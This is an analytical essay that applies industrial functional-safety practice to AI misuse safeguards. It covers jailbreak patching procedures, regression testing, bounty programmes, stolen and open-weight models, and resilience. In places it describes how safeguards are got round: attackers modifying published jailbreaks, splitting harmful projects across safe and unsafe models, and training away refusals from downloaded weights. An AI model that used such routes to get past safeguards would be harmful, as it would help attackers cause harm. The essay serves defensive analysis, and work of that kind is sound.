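The 1997 draft lists "systematic fault experience" as a reason for a request, separately from performance below target. Applied to safeguards, this means one confirmed jailbreak justifies a request before anyone has shown that the overall failure rate is too high. The list also includes changes to the equipment under control, which would presumably cover putting a more capable model behind the same classifier.

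IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis but doesn't explain how to do one. Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues, in *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?*, suggest that engineers start by tracing which code, documents, tests and earlier analyses the change affects. This is much harder with a trained classifier. An engineer can look up which parts of a program use a changed function, but retraining may alter many of a classifier's parameters, and nobody can tell by inspecting them which earlier decisions will change. The developer therefore has to rely more on tests.

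### The cost of haste and the cost of delay

Lundteigen recalls that when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, some engineers opposed using them for safety because software was easier to modify than hard-wired relays, and a change might accidentally introduce a fault. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, later studied 34 incidents involving control systems. Changes after commissioning were the main cause of about seven of them (20 per cent), according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. The sample is small and the analysis dates from 1995, but HSE still considered the findings valid in *Out of control* (2003).

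Myklebust and colleagues point out that doing nothing also carries risks. In *Agile Change Impact Analysis of Safety Critical Software*, Stålhane, Hanssen and colleagues are concerned that a full analysis at the outset delays the start of the work. They propose doing a short analysis first and the rest during development, though nobody in industry had yet applied the idea when they wrote.

A delay in fixing a fault probably does more harm in a misuse safeguard than in most plants' safety systems. A hidden fault in a shutdown system does no harm until the conditions that expose it occur, whereas publishing a jailbreak encourages people to try it.

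An invented example compares the harm from delaying a patch to test it with the harm from releasing a faulty one. An open jailbreak causes 2 units of harm a day. A patch would close it, but has a 5 per cent chance of breaking an older protection, which would cause 20 units of harm a day until someone noticed. Three days of testing would catch four out of five such faults, and seven days would catch them all. The developer fixes any fault as soon as it finds one.

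| Policy | Harm from the open jailbreak | Expected harm from a faulty patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once; a fault goes unnoticed for 10 days | 0 | 0.05 × 20 × 10 = 10 | 10 |
| Test for 3 days; a fault goes unnoticed for 10 days | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0.01 × 20 × 10 = 2 | 8 |
| Test for 7 days | 7 × 2 = 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Release at once; a fault goes unnoticed for 1 day | 0 | 0.05 × 20 × 1 = 1 | 1 |

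Some testing is better than none here, but a full week of it is worse than none. Noticing a fault quickly helps most, so the developer should keep sending its own test attacks to the live system. Plant engineers similarly test shutdown valves at regular intervals. Lundteigen notes that testing more often compensates for equipment that isn't reliable enough, though it doesn't make the equipment more reliable.

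### What "over 99 per cent" shows

After the Amazon report that preceded Fable 5's suspension in June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it in over 99 per cent of cases. Because the model was suspended, ordinary users could not exploit the weakness while Anthropic prepared the patch. Most developers will have to patch a model while people are still using it.

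Anthropic did not publish the number of trials. By the rule of three, about 300 independent trials without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that the classifier misses the technique less than 1 per cent of the time. The same claim would require about 470 trials if there were one failure and about 770 if there were three. Anthropic says that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still provide some information, though not enough to help an attacker. If the tests included such cases and Anthropic counted them as failures, 300 trials would not have been enough.

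The figure may also be just the share of trials the classifier blocked. One miss in 200 trials would give a block rate of 99.5 per cent, but the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 2.35 per cent. It also matters whether Anthropic tried the technique on many different requests or mostly repeated the same few.

Even a well-supported 99 per cent applies only to the reported technique. It doesn't show how the patched system handles a reworked version or an unrelated attack, or whether it still blocks everything it blocked before. The bounty before launch tested only the earlier safeguards. US government researchers tested both versions, but Anthropic gives no figures for comparing them.

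The patch also caused more false blocks in routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. In the invented service that receives a million requests a day, an increase in false blocks from 0.5 to 0.6 per cent would stop about 1,000 more legitimate requests a day, ten times the number of harmful requests the service receives. A developer should therefore test a patch on ordinary traffic as well as on attacks.

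### Learning to block a jailbreak from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues studied fast patching in *Rapid Response* (2024). They assumed that no defence would stop every attack, and asked how well a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. They used a language model to generate many variations of each observed jailbreak, then updated the defence with these. The best of the five methods they compared was retraining an input classifier. With only one example of each type of jailbreak, it cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for jailbreaks of those types, and by more than 15 for a set that differed from them.

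If a jailbreak works 60 per cent of the time, a 240-fold reduction brings its success rate down to 0.25 per cent, while a 15-fold reduction leaves it at 4 per cent. If every try were independent, someone who made 100 tries would have about a 22 per cent chance of at least one success at the lower rate and a 98 per cent chance at the higher rate. Rapid response should therefore work well against people who copy a published jailbreak, but much less well against someone who can keep modifying it.

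The safety case by Clymer and colleagues, published the following year, relies on fast patching, with daily updates and at most a month to correct a dangerous deployment. But attackers can also automate their searches, as the AI Security Institute did in February 2026, and blocking one attack may not block similar ones, as the institute expected with GPT-5.6. A developer that patches quickly may therefore have to patch often, and each patch could break something.

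### Patching quickly without losing old protections

Lundteigen writes that when a safety function is temporarily out of service, other measures must always compensate for it. A developer can apply the same rule to a known jailbreak by taking a crude measure within hours, such as sending all requests on a subject to a weaker model or accepting them only from vetted users. This blocks many legitimate requests but gives the developer time to test a more precise fix.

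The developer then needs to test the fix against at least two sets of attacks. A *fixed regression set* contains every jailbreak the developer has already patched, and the developer runs it before each release. The total score alone can mislead. Suppose the old and new versions each block 990 of 1,000 saved attacks, but ten attacks that the old version blocked now succeed. The patch has closed ten weaknesses and reopened ten others. The developer should therefore compare the versions attack by attack, and hold the release if a serious old attack works again. Similarly, the programming tool for one of ABB's safety controllers will not load a program that breaks certain rules.

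A *hidden attack set* contains attacks that the people writing the patch have never seen. If the new version does much better on the fixed set than on the hidden one, it has probably learned the old attacks instead of the general pattern. The team learns something about the hidden set from each result, so the set gradually becomes less useful and the developer has to keep adding new attacks.

A patched classifier can also run alongside the old one, with either able to block a request. Every request the old classifier would have blocked stays blocked, which removes most of the risk of losing an earlier protection. Running both takes more computation and causes more false blocks. If the old classifier wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of legitimate requests and the new one 0.3 per cent, the pair will wrongly block between 0.5 and 0.8 per cent, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. The developer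 can retire the old classifier after fully testing the new one. Running old and new versions together does not work for a change to refusal training, because that alters the model itself.

In ordinary software, a *staged release* gives the new version to a small share of users first. This is a good way to find extra false blocks, but it leaves everyone else on the unpatched version, and an attacker could open several accounts to get one that is still unpatched. It is safer to apply the crude block to everyone at once and then replace it with the precise patch in stages.

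*Automatic rollback* restores the previous version when a measurement, such as the share of blocked requests, moves outside a set range. A safeguard's previous version is still vulnerable to the jailbreak that prompted the patch, so the developer should keep the crude block in place when rolling back, and test the old version and the block together before they are needed.

Getting permission may be the slowest part of IEC's sequence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a similar problem in medical devices that use AI, whose manufacturers want to retrain their software without a full review each time. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. The plan includes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has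 authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

A safeguard developer could write a similar plan for retraining a classifier on new jailbreaks. The plan might state the regression tests the new version must pass and the largest acceptable rise in false blocks. A change to the rules about what to block, or a more capable model, would fall outside the plan and need a full impact analysis. HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures* similarly ties the degree of control over a change in operating procedures to whether the change is minor or major. The comparison with the FDA is imperfect because no attacker chooses which patients' scans a medical device reads. The manufacturer can therefore predict fairly well which tests will be relevant, while a safeguard developer may need new tests for an attack it did not foresee.

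IEC TR 63069, a 2019 technical report, explains how to use IEC 61508 alongside IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems. Security measures should protect the safety functions from attack, and engineers evaluate those functions on the assumption that the security measures work. That assumption doesn't suit a misuse safeguard, because a public assistant has to accept messages from attackers and its safeguard has to screen them. The report's advice that safety and security measures must not undermine each other is more useful. Under that advice, a security team would have to check the older protections before releasing an urgent patch, and a safety team would have to consider the harm from waiting before holding one back.

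### How reports reach the developer

A developer must know about a jailbreak before it can patch the safeguard and test it again. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta excluded them from their programmes for reporting vulnerabilities. Google relied on feedback tools in its products, which let a user mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the method that produced it. A developer that receives only the answer may be unable to reproduce the attack or patch the safeguard against it.

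Google argues that fixing such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, citing methods that block a class of jailbreaks after a few examples. They also suspect that some companies fear liability, because a record of a reported jailbreak could help someone suing for negligence. Researchers face legal risks too, since testing for harmful answers usually breaks a developer's usage policy.

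Bounties give people a reason to report a jailbreak instead of selling it, but their confidentiality agreements can slow patching at other companies. Anthropic's bounty programme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent, and OpenAI's has similar terms. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the finder may be free to tell only one of those companies. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks lets the finder tell the others.

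Barton-Cooper and Gleave want bounties to run all year. They would let researchers describe their findings in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. Their proposed clearinghouse would publish how long each company took to fix a jailbreak. A company judged only on speed would have a reason to skip tests, so the statistics should probably also include how often a fixed jailbreak works again.

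Part of this system already exists. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, the software security centre. The tool is at an early stage and depends on AI companies choosing to take part.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, also proposes a larger role for the US government. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency meet model providers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders are ahead. It also wants the government to collect jailbreak reports centrally, assess how severe each one is and respond accordingly. Anthropic's own plans in June included a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. The company also promised to share new safeguards with government partners for independent testing, which would help most if the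 partners reran old attacks as well as the new one.

The finder of a jailbreak could have a shorter wait before publishing than the few months that were the norm for ordinary software, because customers of a hosted assistant don't have to install the update. But if the same jailbreak works on several assistants, the finder has to wait until the slowest developer has had a reasonable time to patch. For a model that people have already downloaded, a patch may never reach every copy.

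### A minimal patch procedure

The procedure below combines IEC's sequence with the faster methods. The first two steps should take hours. The third can be short if an approved change plan already covers the patch.

| Step | What the developer does | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record | Reproduces the jailbreak and logs the affected version, the date and the finder | Nobody can tell which version the attack worked on |
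| 2. Contain | Applies a crude block or restricts access | The attack still works a day later |
| 3. Analyse | Lists the requirements, layers and other current changes that the patch could affect | The analysis mentions only the reported prompt |
| 4. Patch | Trains on many variations of the attack | A simple rewording gets through |
| 5. Test | Runs the reported attack, the fixed set, the hidden set and ordinary requests | An old attack works again, or the hidden set gives much worse results than the fixed one |
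| 6. Approve | Has someone outside the patch team check the results against limits set in advance | The limits change after the results come in |
| 7. Release | Replaces the crude block in stages, with the old classifier still running | False blocks jump in the first group of users |
| 8. Check | Sends test attacks to the live system and keeps a safe version ready to restore | A rollback reopens the original jailbreak |
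| 9. Close | Tells the finder and other affected companies, and adds the attack to the fixed set | The finder hears nothing, or the attack still works on another company's model months later |

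## What the focus on safeguards leaves out

A safeguard can pass every test in its specification while people still use AI to cause serious harm. Khlaaf notes that engineers assess risk by looking at hazards instead of failures, partly because it is often hard to tell how individual failures relate to accidents. An attacker may combine an AI assistant's answers that are harmless on their own, misuse a trusted account, steal the model or download a similar one. The harm may also be one that nobody thought to forbid.

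### Harmless parts of a harmful project

A classifier usually judges one exchange or one conversation at a time, so it can miss a harmful project whose parts look innocent. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired a capable model that reliably refused harmful requests with a weaker one that didn't. The pair produced harmful results far more often than either model alone. The capable model answered only requests that looked harmless, so a test of its safeguards would have recorded no failure. Four of the exploits that Trajectory Labs obtained while testing Claude Fable 5.1 raise the same difficulty because a less capable model supplied the critical steps.

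A developer can partly address this by applying the requirement to everything an account receives over a month instead of to single answers. Anthropic's 30-day data retention makes this check possible, but only for its own models, so a requirement on one assistant can't cover the parts of a project done with other developers' models. Dividing up a project also takes some understanding of it, so this method is probably more useful to skilled attackers than to novices.

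A probability of failure on demand (PFD) covers only answers that are harmful in themselves, and an attacker may be able to cause harm without getting any such answer.

### Trusted users and stolen models

Vetted access removes some safeguards for approved users. If an approved user misuses the model, the safeguards have still worked as specified. Industrial plants have a similar weak point, the maintenance bypass, which lets authorized staff switch off a safety function during repairs. Engineers protect the bypass with keys or passwords and log its use.

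Vetting lowers the share of dangerous users but does not bring it to zero. Suppose a developer approves 500 organizations and each gives 40 employees access. If one employee in 10,000 would misuse the model, the developer should expect two such people among the 20,000. A possible real example is the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, sent them, although a later National Academy of Sciences review found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish the letters' origin.

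To address misuse by vetted users, the developer only needs to add separate requirements for them to the specification, such as limits on each organization's permitted tasks and a review of its logs by someone outside the organization.

Theft is harder to handle. Someone who copies a model's weights, its numerical parameters, gets the model without its classifiers, monitoring or account bans, and can train away its refusals. The thief's use of the model doesn't pass through the developer's servers, so it doesn't change the measured failure rate. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the research organization RAND, identifies about 38 distinct ways to attack the security of weights and defines five security levels, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states.

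In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, theft would come under the claim that the safeguards will stay in place. A thousand hours of jailbreak attempts do not test that claim, which needs separate evidence from people who try to break into the company. A shutdown function's PFD likewise assumes that nobody has removed the valve. The argument therefore depends on the model not being stolen, and if it is stolen, the rest of the argument no longer applies to the thief.

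### Harms that nobody wrote down

Khlaaf gives the example of a language model whose biased answers harm some groups of people. She rates the possible severity as critical, because discrimination or incitement could lead to injuries, and puts the likelihood between one in 1,000 and one in 10. This harm can happen without anyone requesting anything forbidden, in which case a misuse safeguard would face no demand and so could not fail.

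Other harms fall outside the specification because the developer has changed what it prohibits. If a criminal exploits a vulnerability that Fable found under Anthropic's looser rule of September 2026, the safeguards will not have failed, because the rule allows the request. The rule may still be the right one, but we can't tell from the number of failures.

When a plant engineer finds a hazard that the hazard analysis missed, they update the analysis and add a requirement. The same remedy works for an AI assistant, but the list of hazards is much longer. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model has so many possible applications that evaluating its safety is intractable unless someone defines the conditions in which it is supposed to work. She borrows a solution from self-driving cars, the *operational design domain*. A car's domain might be motorways in dry weather, and the safety analysis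 then covers only those conditions.

An assistant's domain might be one hospital's staff and a fixed set of tasks. A company building a product for the hospital could specify that domain. A developer offering the same model to everyone would find this much harder, and might have to settle for listing the harms its safeguards cover. A good score would then support a claim about those harms, which is narrower than a claim that the model is safe.

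### How long a hosted safeguard can matter

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so nobody has to steal it. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, users with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, and the developer can't recall copies already downloaded.

The safeguards that come with these models are often weak anyway. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of its offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was more favourable, describing the model's performance on safeguards and security as "mixed". In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques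 got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but failed on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic, which published these results, competes with Z.ai.

For a model that anyone can download, the objection is right and the safety function framing fails, at least against a capable attacker. A PFD describes a protective function that stays installed, but this attacker can remove it. A measured refusal rate still applies to people who use the model without modifying it.

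Open models also limit what safeguards on hosted models can achieve. A hosted safeguard can keep a given ability out of reach roughly until an open model can give the same help.

Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. AISI compared models on cyber tasks in July 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives an October estimate from the research group Epoch AI, based on an index of cyber tests. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index of general ability. For each open model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high and counted the days since its release.

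| Estimate | Open model | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July, cyber | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October, cyber | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December, general | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| Raschka, December, general | Amazon Ergo (US) | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |

The two cyber estimates use different tests and count from different dates, so they do not show that the gap is widening. AISI's own comparison shows the gap narrowing, from 6–10 months through most of 2025. Mantell and Stewart (2026) point out in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores behind Epoch AI's estimate come from only a few tests. On general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

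The December and October figures also overstate how long the safeguards were in place before a comparable open model came out. They measure the lag on the day of the estimate, and that lag keeps growing until a better open model appears. A hosted safeguard loses most of its value on the day the comparable weights are released. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, only 64 days after the launch of Fable 5.1. By then an open model had also passed the general score of the original Fable 5, at most 148 days after its launch. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai would publish GLM-5.3's weights two weeks later. If it did, the lag at release was closer to five months than to Epoch AI's six to seven.

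In the invented uplift example, safeguards cut the added harm from 45 to 15 units a year, preventing 30. If an equally capable open model appeared after five months and every attacker switched to it, the safeguards would prevent roughly 12.5 units in the first year (30 × 5/12) and none after that.

In practice the protection may last longer. A similar score on a general index doesn't mean two models are equally useful for every kind of harm, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other subjects. The largest open models also need far more computing power than a home computer has. But cost is unlikely to deter a serious attacker. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the closed models it matched.

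A developer that keeps releasing better models keeps having new abilities to safeguard. When an open model catches up with Fable 5.1, the safeguards on Fable 5.2 still cover whatever the newer model can do beyond it. Open weights therefore limit how long the framing applies to each hosted model, and a safety case should state how long the developer expects its safeguards to matter. Recent evidence suggests two to seven months for each new level of ability.

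### Removing the hazard

A deeper objection is that the hazard lies in what the model can do, and that safeguards are the wrong place to start. The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz titled a 1978 article "What you don't have, can't leak". In his approach, *inherently safer design*, engineers consider whether a plant can hold less of a dangerous material, or use a safer one, before they add alarms and shutdown valves. The gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984 was an intermediate product, and Kletz pointed out that storing so much of it was convenient but not essential.

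An AI model without a dangerous ability would need no safeguard against people who want to use that ability, because they could not get it by jailbreaking, stealing or downloading the model.

One way to remove an ability is to filter the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on data that left out documents about dual-use biology. The models' unrelated abilities did not noticeably suffer, and the missing knowledge was hard to restore, even with up to 300 million tokens of further training on related text. But the models could still use such information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

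The results for hacking are less encouraging. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI removed security-related data from two stages of the model's training. It tested the effect on an internal set of tasks that require a working exploit (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A version trained with that data solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0 per cent. Removing the data cut the success rate by a factor of about 1.1, whereas the pressure vessel's relief valve cut the accident rate by a factor of 10.

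The difference is probably because dangerous biology depends more on particular facts, which a developer can leave out, while hacking draws on general programming skill. Moonshot reported that the hacking ability came from broad training on code, without deliberate teaching. Removing much more of it might therefore make the model worse at ordinary programming. The comparison is still valuable because few developers publish results with and without such a measure.

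Moonshot also defended the release by saying that Kimi K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This claim about added risk depends on rivals having released their models first and on their safeguards making little difference. An attacker who could not get past those safeguards would gain a good deal from an open model at the same level.

Developers can also withhold a model or delay its release. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders had about five months before a comparable open model arrived. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, during which it planned to test its safeguards and let selected security partners use the model. Both delays gave people time to prepare, but the hazard still existed,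 and somebody could have stolen the weights in the meantime.

One company's restraint doesn't bind other companies either. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, called on organizations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed they could restrict offensive cyber abilities to benign users.

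A good functional-safety reply to Kletz's principle is that some hazards can't be designed out. The pressure vessel has to hold an explosive mixture because it is used to separate that mixture, so its owner has to guard against the hazard. Vaccine research and network defence likewise need some of the knowledge that makes a model dangerous. IEC 61508 applies to the hazards that remain after such design decisions.

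The framing therefore still holds, but it has to account for inherently safer design. A developer should explain why it kept a dangerous ability before presenting evidence that safeguards can contain that ability. For an open-weight model, this explanation may be most of the safety case, because the model's design is the only protection that every copy keeps.

### Safety depends on where the model is used

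In the 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to looking for safety inside a model at all. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or for phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords. The danger often lies in a link that the sender adds later. They therefore argue that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, such as email filters that check where links lead. Their later essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as the same general kind of technology as electricity and the internet.

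The argument refutes any claim that a model is safe because it refused a high share of test requests, but functional safety doesn't support that claim either. A PFD applies to a safety function in a particular plant with particular demands, and in Zhao's formula a program's failure rate depends on who uses it. Khlaaf's operational design domain starts from the same idea. Someone who measures a safeguard in a stated deployment, against stated attackers, is already treating context as part of safety.

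The email example also works better for some harms than for others. Phishing has to get past filters, browsers and the recipient's suspicion before it does any damage. Creating sexual images of children is itself harmful, and outside defences can't undo that harm. Detailed help with a pathogen falls in between, because barriers outside the model, such as screening of DNA orders, may still stop an attack, but a failure could be catastrophic. A strong safeguard close to the model is easier to justify when there are few later chances to stop the harm.

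### Making society harder to harm

Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, propose adaptation, which means reducing the harm that follows from a given AI ability once it has spread to a given extent. They divide the measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. Against ransomware, for example, a government could prosecute the gangs, and a hospital could patch its systems and keep good backups so that it could recover without paying.

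In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also want a broad portfolio of defences. They call resilience the most neglected part today and argue that it "must become central".

The main advantage of resilience is that it works whichever model the attacker uses. Suppose that in the invented uplift example, 25 of the 50 yearly attempts use the safeguarded assistant and each has a 0.4 per cent chance of success. The other 25 use an open model and each has a 1 per cent chance. Each success causes 100 units of harm. A perfect safeguard would reduce the chance of success with the safeguarded assistant to 0.1 per cent, the same as without AI.

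| Change | Harm through the hosted assistant | Harm through the open model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| The hosted safeguard becomes perfect | 2.5 | 25 | 27.5 |
| Better defences halve the damage per success | 5 | 12.5 | 17.5 |

If there were no open model and all 50 attempts went through the hosted assistant, a perfect safeguard would become the better option. It would cut the harm from 20 units to 5, while better defences would cut it only to 10. The sooner open models catch up, the stronger the case for spending on defences. The table also assumes that nobody switches models. If blocked attackers moved to the open model, perfecting the safeguard would achieve even less than the table shows.

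Halving the damage is hard in practice. Software companies often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Shipping updates faster would give attackers less time to exploit the published fixes, whichever model they use, but it would also leave less time to test the updates.

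The strain was visible by October 2026, when a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, called it the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialize. He also thought that reports of overstretched responders showed the system working, since more people and money were going into repairs. That is a hopeful reading, because overstretched responders have little capacity left for another wave.

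Resilience adds to the safety function framing, and the uplift model can already include it. Clymer and colleagues left out a more ambitious argument, that open-weight models might offset their own danger by making society more resilient. The argument is not absurd, since GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro can help defenders as well as attackers. But it would need evidence that defenders gain more than attackers, and including resilience in the uplift model doesn't provide that evidence.

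Another reply to all these objections is that a measured safeguard is better than an unmeasured one, even if the focus on safeguards omits other routes to harm. A developer that tests its safeguard can notice when an update weakens it, and can stop calling it "robust" if the evidence doesn't support that.

Measurement can draw money and attention towards whatever is measured. A company that reports jailbreak rates has good reason to pay for another round of red-teaming, and much less reason to pay for a hospital's backups. Regulators who rely on those rates could make the same mistake. They could reduce that risk by asking each developer to estimate how much of the expected harm could involve its hosted service, and how soon an open model is likely to offer the same help.
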